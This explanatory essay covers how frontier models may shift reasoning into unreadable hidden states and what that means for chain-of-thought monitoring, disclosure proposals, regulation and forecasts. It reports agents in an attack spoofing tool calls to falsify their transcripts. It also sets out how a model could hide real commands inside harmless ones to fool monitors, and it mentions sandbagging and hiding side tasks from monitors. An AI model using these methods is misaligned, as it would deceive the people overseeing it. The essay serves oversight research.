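Suppose a developer would gain 10 units of value from hidden reasoning but lose 4 by giving up the practical uses of the text, while weaker oversight would harm everyone else by 20. The developer would gain a net 6 units by switching, but the overall result would be a loss of 14. If hidden reasoning were worth only 3 units, the developer would keep the text even without an agreement. In this example, agreements matter when the gain is between 4 and 24, and the temptation to break one rises with the gain.

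A developer that holds back may also lose customers to one that doesn't. So it has to guess what its rivals are doing, which is why Pachocki worried that false reports about Astra could start a race. If every developer would keep readable reasoning as long as the others did, reliable information about one another's designs could be enough to prevent the race. But if one would switch regardless, the others would need a way to stop or penalize it. Axios' *AI models are becoming unknowable* (2026) observes that models may be getting safer while they get harder to monitor, and that nobody knows who is in charge of the outcome.

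Companies do sometimes put themselves at a disadvantage for the sake of safety. In August 2026, after the Hugging Face attack and early signs of Astra's hacking ability, OpenAI slowed its own work for a time to strengthen its safeguards, as it explained in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*. That slowdown was temporary, but a developer that gives up an architecture is at a disadvantage for as long as its rivals use it.

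OpenAI's *AI progress and recommendations* also says that leading laboratories should agree on shared safety principles and on ways to reduce race dynamics. For example, it says that common standards for AI control evaluations, which test whether safeguards hold against an uncooperative model, could help. A standard for architecture would fit the same approach and would have to cover models that companies use internally as well as those they sell.

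### Is a fragile signal worth protecting?

In May 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute published *Loss of Oversight*, a broad study of human oversight of AI systems. Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues drew on the research literature and interviews with 25 experts from AI developers, governments, non-profits and universities. They concluded that current oversight depends on properties of AI systems, including readable reasoning, that are likely to erode unless someone acts.

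UK AISI's *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?* lists more than twenty ways oversight could deteriorate, with ratings of each one's likelihood and severity for the period before AI research is fully automated. The experts disagreed about whether latent reasoning would take over. If it did, the paper says, one of the strongest present sources of oversight would disappear. Some of the loss could also go unnoticed, because developers don't routinely track many of the properties involved.

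The study treats memory as a separate problem, because future systems might store vectors instead of text or keep changing their weights between sessions. A developer could therefore keep a readable chain of thought and still lose track of what a system had learned or planned earlier. The study recommends preserving text for both reasoning and memory "where possible", which leaves developers a lot of discretion over when to do so.

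Training can also weaken monitoring indirectly. Korbak and colleagues note that if developers repeatedly use a monitor to find and fix loopholes in their training tasks, the remaining loopholes will be the ones the monitor can't detect. Harmless-looking text could then give developers false confidence.

Korbak and colleagues reply that they want CoT monitoring as an extra layer alongside other safeguards. If, for example, a monitor of actions misses 40 per cent of bad behaviour and a monitor of the chain of thought misses 20 per cent, the two together miss only 8 per cent (0.4 × 0.2), provided their mistakes are unrelated. If the text gets so much worse that the second monitor misses 60 per cent, the two together miss 24 per cent, which is still better than the 40 per cent missed by the action monitor alone.

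The benefit shrinks if both monitors miss the same cases. It also depends on the type of misbehaviour. When a model deliberately does badly on a test, the chain of thought may be almost the only evidence. The objection is therefore much stronger against a developer who relies on CoT monitoring alone to rule out such behaviour than against one who uses it as an additional check.

The possible replacements aren't ready either. According to Taylor, who summarised the study, developers are starting to use simple probes of hidden states in some products, but more advanced methods aren't mature enough for broad safety-critical use. Many of the experts thought training models to be honest about their own behaviour could become a central method with enough work. Until then, the chain of thought is among the best evidence for convincing decision-makers that they need to act.

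The fragility of chain-of-thought readability is a reason to measure it often, have a fallback, and avoid damaging it unnecessarily. Taylor and his co-authors recommend that developers state which properties their safety arguments depend on and forecast whether those properties will last. They also want developers to keep the most informative signals out of training, so that at least one check remains independent of what the model was rewarded for.

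### Could outsiders verify a model's depth?

Redwood Research's *Proposal for tracking the effects of architecture on monitorability* (2026) sets out what companies could disclose. It came out in September, nine days after the news about Astra's loops, and asks companies to do the following:

- Report the opaque serial depth of their models, with outside verification, and describe how their agents communicate.
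- Share evidence about how easy the models are to monitor, perhaps every six months, and let outside experts check it and run their own tests.
- Publish a policy that says which architectures they consider risky, what evidence would clear one, and how they weigh performance against monitorability.

The reports would cover every general-purpose model at least as capable as the best public model of six months earlier, including research prototypes. Outsiders could then learn about a new design before its release, when the company could abandon it more cheaply. Companies would also say roughly how much computing power and how many researchers they devote to risky architectures.

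Developers may object that a depth figure would reveal their designs. Redwood suggests that a company could reveal less by reporting its model's depth as a multiple of an open-weight model's depth, with both calculated the same way. The table does this for the 60-layer example model, using Redwood's figure of 1,954 for Gemma 3 1B.

| Version of the example model | Depth | Multiple of Gemma 3 1B |
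|---|---|---|
| 60 layers, no loops | 5,160 | 2.6 |
| 60 layers, two loops | 10,320 | 5.3 |
| 120 layers, no loops | 10,320 | 5.3 |
| 60 layers, three loops | 15,480 | 7.9 |
| 60 layers, hidden state fed back for 1,000 steps | 5.16 million | About 2,640 |

A rival couldn't tell from a depth of 10,320 whether the developer had used loops or extra layers, but could estimate the number of layer passes. Using Sheffield and colleagues' formula, the rival would get between 115 and 126 passes for a text of 131,072 tokens if the hidden state has between 4,096 and 16,384 numbers. A company that wanted to keep the number of passes secret could round the multiple. Even if the company rounded it to the nearest power of ten, a rival could still tell whether the model fed back its hidden state over long stretches, but not whether it used two loops or three.

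Pachocki has already published a ratio of this kind, so OpenAI evidently doesn't consider every such comparison too revealing. But he used GPT-4 as the reference, and its depth is secret. If the reference were an open-weight model, anyone could calculate the other model's depth from the ratio.

Someone also has to check that the figure is true. Redwood thinks an outside evaluator could do this without seeing the architecture, by interviewing employees and giving them a way to report false claims. An interviewer could ask several engineers separately how many layers a token passes through, and whether any hidden state from the last layer returns to the first. The engineers would all have to tell the same lie to deceive the evaluator. Interviews would work less well if only a few people knew the full design or if the company chose who was interviewed.

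Google DeepMind has a program that calculates depth from a model's code. A company could also run this program on its own machines while the evaluator watched, and release only the result. The evaluator would still need assurance that the code belonged to the model in use. The software that runs the agents would need a separate check, because the model's code doesn't show whether that software saves hidden states between calls. Redwood also concedes that agents could share parts of their stored keys and values with only a small increase in depth. It therefore looks feasible to verify the depth of a single model without full disclosure, but harder to do so for a group of communicating agents.

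An evaluator could also measure what the model does. Redwood suggests comparing a model's scores without written reasoning to its overall ability, as measured by the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks. If a new method raised the scores without written reasoning much more than past trends would predict from overall ability, the model would probably be doing more of its reasoning without writing it down. The comparison wouldn't reveal the model's design, but the model might need substantial fine-tuning before it showed what it could do without writing.

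Redwood's stress tests would measure the danger more directly. The tester gives a model an ordinary task and a harmful side task, and tells it to complete both without being caught by a monitor that reads its chain of thought. The tester starts with a simple instruction, then tries a carefully improved prompt, then does some fine-tuning, partly in case the model is deliberately underperforming. A design would look risky if a little training taught the model to hide the side task, even if it never did so by default.

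The proposal would help developers that are willing to hold back as long as their rivals do, because each could see what the others were building. It wouldn't require any company to give up an architecture, so a developer determined to switch could publish an accurate report and go ahead.

### Laws and agreements by December 2026

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which six companies signed in September 2026, is the closest thing to a general agreement between developers. Homeland Security News Wire's *Trump’s AI Safety Pact Is Toothless. But There Is a Path Forward*, by a former negotiator for the US committee that reviews foreign investment, judges the accord by that committee's standards, which are that an agreement should be effective, verifiable, monitorable and enforceable. The accord says only that companies "should" adopt controls and audits, and it doesn't change their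 commercial incentives. Redwood's reports would help verify an agreement but wouldn't solve the problem of enforcing it.

The companies have since agreed to hire an external auditor to monitor model safety by 31 December 2026 and to have minimum standards for internal controls by 31 January 2027, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*. The published milestones don't mention architecture or readable reasoning. But an auditor inside each company could verify depth reports if the companies added them to the auditor's task.

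Cullen O'Keefe and Winter (2026), in *Suspicious Minds*, argue that developers must not make AI more capable at the expense of people's ability to scrutinise it, citing the Hugging Face attack and a series of similar incidents. On their argument, readable reasoning matters for legal accountability as well as for research.

US states have started to regulate the most advanced models. Tam reports in *United States* that California already requires large developers to publish safety frameworks and report critical incidents. New York's law takes effect in January 2027, and Illinois will require annual independent audits from 2028. Connecticut's narrower law protects whistleblowers, which could matter for a scheme that relies on employees to expose false depth reports. As Tam describes them, none of these laws restricts architecture.

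Three federal proposals would go further. The SAFE AI Act, the MONITOR Act and the FRONTIER Act would each create a regulator in the Commerce Department with power to block dangerous models (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026, *The strongest AI bills yet*). As of early December, none had become law, and the SAFE AI Act was still a discussion draft.

SAFE would place government evaluators inside companies and let officials require "specified levels of meaningful human oversight". Hashim and colleagues mention no provision specifically about chains of thought or recurrence, but such a requirement might be broad enough to cover a model whose reasoning nobody could read. It would also bind every developer at once, unlike a company's own promise. Apart from emergency powers to halt a model, most of SAFE's measures would take effect only 18 months after it became law.

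## How soon could frontier models reason mostly out of sight?

Whether rules like SAFE's would come in time depends on how soon leading models move their reasoning into hidden states. Forecasts made before Astra range from March 2027 to after 2030. They differ partly because some forecasters use "neuralese" for a model that runs a few layers twice, and others for one that takes a million steps without writing anything.

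### The date in AI 2027

The best-known date comes from *AI 2027*, a month-by-month scenario of how AI might overtake people, which Kokotajlo and four co-authors published in April 2025. According to a teaching walkthrough of the scenario, "neuralese recurrence and memory" arrives in March 2027, when the AIs in the story have nearly automated coding. The new method replaces or greatly adds to their written reasoning. In the branch that ends badly, the AIs stop thinking in English and send hidden states to one another, according to Astral Codex Ten's *My Takeaways From AI 2027*.

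Co-author Eli Lifland explained how to read such dates in an August 2026 podcast interview, AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027*. The team wanted the story to be as plausible as such a detailed story could be, and knew that many of the details were individually unlikely. For the main points, they tried to choose what they thought most likely. Nearly all of them saw 2027 as at or near the most likely year for AI to automate human work, but the most likely year can come well before the date by which the odds reach 50%. Kokotajlo's 50% date was 2027 when the team began writing and had moved later by publication. Changing the dates would have meant a lot of rewriting, so they mostly left them alone. March 2027 is therefore a plausible date for neuralese in one possible future, but the team didn't claim even odds of it by then.

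AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) found that progress on quantitative measures had run at roughly 65 per cent of the pace AI 2027 predicted. The scenario allows 23 months between its publication and neuralese. At 65 per cent of the pace, that would take about 35 months, moving the date to around March 2028. This is only a rough guide, because the timing of a single breakthrough needn't follow the pace of benchmark scores.

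Kokotajlo and his co-authors also acknowledged that the first AIs to automate AI research might still think in mostly faithful English, which would make misbehaviour easier to notice and the story more hopeful. In *My AI Predictions for 2027*, Lunt called the scenario's predictions "way off" and forecast that models would still reason in text at the end of 2027.

### Roger's 100,000 operations

The safety researcher Fabien Roger put the question more exactly in *Will early transformative AIs primarily use text to store intermediate thoughts*. By an early transformative AI, he means the first publicly announced system that speeds up AI progress 30-fold, so that AI companies do in 10 days what would have taken them 300 with the AI of 2020. Such a system "primarily uses text" if it meets two conditions when it generates an answer:

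- Information never passes through more than 100,000 serial operations without going through a readable format, such as tokens that are mostly words or parts of words.
- The whole answer takes at least a million serial operations.

To pass Roger's test, the text has to make sense to some human readers, but it doesn't have to faithfully reflect the model's reasoning, so a model could pass and still mislead its monitor.

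Roger counts only heavy operations, such as multiplying by a matrix. He counts four per layer, two for attention and two for the small network after it. GPT-3 has 96 layers, so one forward pass takes 384 operations, or about 400. Reaching 100,000 would take 250 passes through all the layers. A model of that size that fed back its hidden state would do this in 250 tokens, about the length of a long paragraph. Roger notes that if a neuron needs a millisecond to respond, a human brain can do 100,000 serial steps in 100 seconds.

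This count is much coarser than circuit depth, which breaks each matrix multiplication into many small steps. The 60-layer example model takes 240 operations per pass by Roger's count and 5,160 steps by Redwood Research's formula. The model would need about 417 loops to reach Roger's threshold of 100,000. Comparing Redwood's figure with that threshold would wrongly suggest that 20 loops were enough.

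In December 2025, traders on Manifold, a site where people bet play money, gave a 47 per cent chance of yes to the question *Will early transformative AIs primarily use text?*, down from 56 per cent in May. About ten people had traded, so one person's change of mind could account for the drop.

Arike's *13 Arguments About a Transition to Neuralese AIs* (2025) lowers the limit to 10,000 operations, because a model that did 100,000 without writing anything out would already be very different from any model in use. Arike counts five operations per layer, which gives 470 per forward pass for Qwen3-235B, an open-weight model with 94 layers. It would exceed the limit on its 22nd pass.

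### Would much less be enough?

Geoffrey Irving, another safety researcher, thinks limits of this kind offer little protection. Arike (2026), in *How concerned should we be about Astra's recurrent architecture?*, quotes his posts from the days after the news about Astra. Irving had asked specialists in circuit complexity how much safety a depth limit provides, and they told him the limit has to be very low to achieve much. He called a depth in the hundreds a "fake bound". A company could truthfully say that its looped model still writes an English token every so often, but this would not be reassuring.

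Arike assumes that Irving meant hundreds of layers, since even GPT-3 takes hundreds of operations. If so, Astra may already be in the range that worries Irving. But the specialists gave a general answer about circuits and didn't specify the depth at which a language model could plan something harmful.

In the Hugging Face attack, the agents tampered with their own transcripts by spoofing tool calls, so the record differed from what the tools really did. Greenblatt describes how a model with a lot of hidden reasoning could go further and produce a false but consistent transcript. It would hide each real command inside a harmless-looking one, have its own software carry out the real command, and receive the result in disguised form.

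Arike used to think that to escape oversight, a model would need to make elaborate plans about its monitors and developer without writing them down. He now thinks it might only need to work out how to spoof its tools, because it could do the rest of its thinking inside the hidden calls. He doubts that twice GPT-4's depth is enough for this but thinks 10 or 20 times might be. If GPT-4 had 120 layers, a figure Astral Codex Ten made up, 10 to 20 times that depth would be 4,800 to 9,600 operations by Roger's count, less than a tenth of Roger's threshold.

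These figures are guesses. Joey Yudelson used the trend in no-CoT time horizons to estimate that a model would need six to eight times as many layers to double its ability to complete a side task without a monitor noticing, and extra loops may add less than extra layers. OpenAI's monitoring wasn't running during the attack, so the agents' spoofing was never tested against it. Still, Irving's point is a valid objection to treating 100,000 operations as a safety limit. Roger chose the figure to describe a kind of AI, and a model could become hard to oversee long before it stopped "primarily using text".

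### Which forecasts has Astra borne out?

Several other forecasting questions use their own definitions. All the forecasts below predate the news about Astra, and the Manifold questions each had 7 to 22 traders.

Manifold's question *By which date will the state-of-the-art LLM use latent space to reason?* has the loosest definition. It requires the best reasoning model to process a hidden state with the same weights at least once more before writing anything, and the question's creator has said that loops like Huginn's count.

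Manifold's *By what date will at least one SOTA reasoning model use neuralese?* is a stricter question. It requires that at least one of the three to five best models be able to pass a hidden state through part of the network "an arbitrary number of times" without turning it into a token. The full-bandwidth transformer's design would qualify, even though the model writes ordinary text.

Manifold's *Will a SotA AI model be trained to think in "neuralese"*, which runs to the end of 2030, depends on whether people can follow the model's thinking. An ordinary transformer whose written reasoning had become gibberish in training would probably count. Manifold's *Will there be a significant advancement in frontier AI model architecture* requires a model that differs meaningfully from a transformer writing one token at a time. On Metaculus' *When will an AI model using neuralese recurrence be first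 released* (2025), forecasters predict the date of the first public release.

| Forecast | Date or probability (when recorded) | Does Astra count? |
|---|---|---|
| *AI 2027*: hidden states replace or greatly extend written reasoning | March 2027 (April 2025) | No |
| Manifold: best model reuses its weights before writing | 39% by January 2027, 57% by January 2028, 65% by January 2029 (April 2026) | Yes, if the reports of loops are right and the creator judges it the best model |
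| Manifold: arbitrary number of unwritten passes | 38% by January 2027, 54% by January 2028, 66% by January 2029, 87% by January 2030 (December 2025) | Not if the number of loops is fixed |
| Manifold: people can't follow the reasoning | 70% by the end of 2030 (February 2026) | Not so far |
| Manifold: significantly different architecture | 28% by the end of 2026 (May 2026) | Probably not |
| Metaculus: first public model with neuralese recurrence | December 2027 (November 2025) | Only if a few loops count as neuralese |
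| Manifold: early transformative AI primarily uses text | 47% (December 2025) | Open; Astra is far below the threshold |

Astra has probably made the loosest forecast come true, sooner than most traders expected, but the others remain open. If GPT-4 had 120 layers and Astra ran twice as many, Astra would do 960 operations per token by Roger's count, about 1 per cent of his threshold. It would pass a million operations after roughly 1,050 tokens. So if a model like Astra were the first to speed up research 30-fold, Roger's question would resolve in favour of text.

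The Manifold and Metaculus forecasts are weak evidence for any particular date. The two dated Manifold questions had almost the same odds for January 2028 and January 2029, although the strict one describes a much bigger change. Traders seem to have been betting on a general idea of neuralese rather than on the definitions, and only seven people had traded on the strict version. Manifold's question about 2030 fell from 86 per cent in November 2025 to 70 per cent three months later. The Metaculus median was June 2027 in August 2025, with 13 forecasters, and had moved back by almost six months by the time there were 49.

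Much of the argument about Astra was also about terminology. *What is neuralese?* describes the model as reusing layers in "a neuralese recurrent loop". Raschka describes the same mechanism but sees little cause for alarm, comparing Astra with Nanbeige 4.2, which runs a stack of 22 layers twice and so works much like a 44-layer model. In Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander, a co-author of *AI 2027*, joked that the scenario's invention had arrived, then explained that limited looping amounts to adding layers. Kahn (2026) reports in *Safety experts warn novel design of OpenAI's Astra model* that Kokotajlo asked Pachocki to lead work on an industry standard with "thoughtful technical specifications", which would at least give forecasters a common definition to bet on.

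### Growth in ordinary models

Forecasters also disagree about facts, such as how many loops are worth the extra compute and whether hidden-state feedback works in large models. The answers differ for each way that reasoning could move out of sight.

Ordinary transformers need only further training and scaling to do more reasoning without writing it out. If depth keeps growing by the 22 per cent a year that Sheffield and colleagues estimate, a model that now takes 470 operations per pass would need about 15 years to reach Arike's limit and 27 to reach Roger's. By these definitions, growth in depth alone won't produce neuralese for a long time.

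But models are also learning to do more with the depth they have. If the no-CoT time horizon keeps growing, but more slowly than the horizon with written reasoning, models will answer more and more short questions without visible reasoning but still need text for their longest projects. An early sign would be models leaving the chain of thought empty, with no loss of accuracy, on tasks where they used to write pages. Astra's shorter chains may be a first example, however much the loops contributed to them.

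### More loops per token

Loops would hide most of a model's reasoning only if a developer trained a large model to use dozens or hundreds of them and found them worth the cost. Published designs have been moving toward fewer loops, from an average of 32 in Huginn to two in Loopie.

Alexander explains why there should be a limit to useful looping. With a fixed amount of computation, a model that uses more on each token can write fewer tokens, so at some point the loss of tokens outweighs the benefit of another loop. He asked Claude Fable, an Anthropic model, to compare the gains in units of a model generation, such as the step from GPT-4 to GPT-5. It estimated a gain of 0.03 of a generation from doubling the layers by looping and 0.25 from adding the same number of real layers. These are a model's guesses, but loops did add less knowledge than new layers in the experiments with Huginn. Training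 time is another obstacle. Arike noted in a 2025 post that developers rarely train a model for more than six months, and a deeper model gets through fewer batches of text in that time because each batch takes longer.

Kahn, on the other hand, cites studies in which looped models matched ordinary ones with 50 to 90 per cent less computing power. Every developer would have a strong reason to use looped models if such savings held for the largest models, but the comparisons at equal computation show nothing close to them. Kahn also notes that hidden reasoning makes a model harder for rivals to copy by training on its output. This is probably only a small incentive, because companies can already keep the raw reasoning text private.

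If anyone builds a model that performs 10,000 operations between tokens, Arike expects it to be a looped one. Its developer could save compute by doing most of the training with few loops and raising the number near the end. Greenblatt asked OpenAI three questions that are a good guide to the early signs: whether anyone could run Astra at much greater depth after little or no extra training, whether its unwritten reasoning had jumped above the trend, and whether the design made it natural to add many more loops next time. Tests by the UK AI Security Institute have since suggested that there was a jump, but not what caused it. OpenAI hasn't answered the other two questions.

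### Feeding back the hidden state

Hidden-state feedback is the route that could change things suddenly. A model with GPT-3's depth would pass Roger's limit within a few hundred tokens of its first answer, and the strict Manifold question would resolve as soon as one of the best models used such a design. Before that happens, a developer has to make the training affordable, teach the model to use long hidden chains, and show that a large model gains enough to justify the effort.

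Alexander says that nobody can yet train a model to reason entirely without text, because models learn how to reason largely from human writing. A commenter on Manifold's *Will the state-of-the-art AI model use latent space to reason by 2026?* who had reproduced Coconut found that it saved tokens but used a lot of computing power. Arike argues in a 2025 post that researchers have known for 30 years why recurrent networks are hard to train, so someone would probably have found any easy solution by now.

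The main argument for expecting a switch is that a recurrent model could, in principle, do everything a model with a written chain of thought can do, and skip the writing whenever that was more efficient. Arike also notes that some people report thinking for long periods without words, but gives this little weight. After listing six arguments for a transition and seven against, he had no confident opinion, though he was slightly more inclined than the markets to think transformers would last.

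Since then, the full-bandwidth transformer has greatly reduced the compute needed to train models with feedback, but so far only in small models and with modest gains. On that evidence, the 54 per cent probability that Manifold's traders gave for January 2028 looks high. But the researchers best placed to know work at companies that don't publish their designs, and a company could add feedback to a trained transformer without starting again.

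Developers' promises don't rule out models that reason mostly out of sight, and attitudes inside the companies may vary. Another commenter on the same Manifold question summarised a podcast with Jack Rae, a technical lead on Google's Gemini 2.5. Rae reportedly didn't want to make latent reasoning taboo and expected future capabilities to make it easier to interpret.

The clearest early sign would be a result showing that feedback helps larger models more, especially after reinforcement learning on long tasks. If companies kept such results secret, outsiders would have to look for indirect signs, such as a developer that stopped comparing its models' depth with GPT-4's. Job advertisements are a weaker clue. Arike quotes one from OpenAI that mentions "preparing for potential losses of Chain-of-Thought monitorability", but Pachocki expects such losses even if the architecture stays the same.
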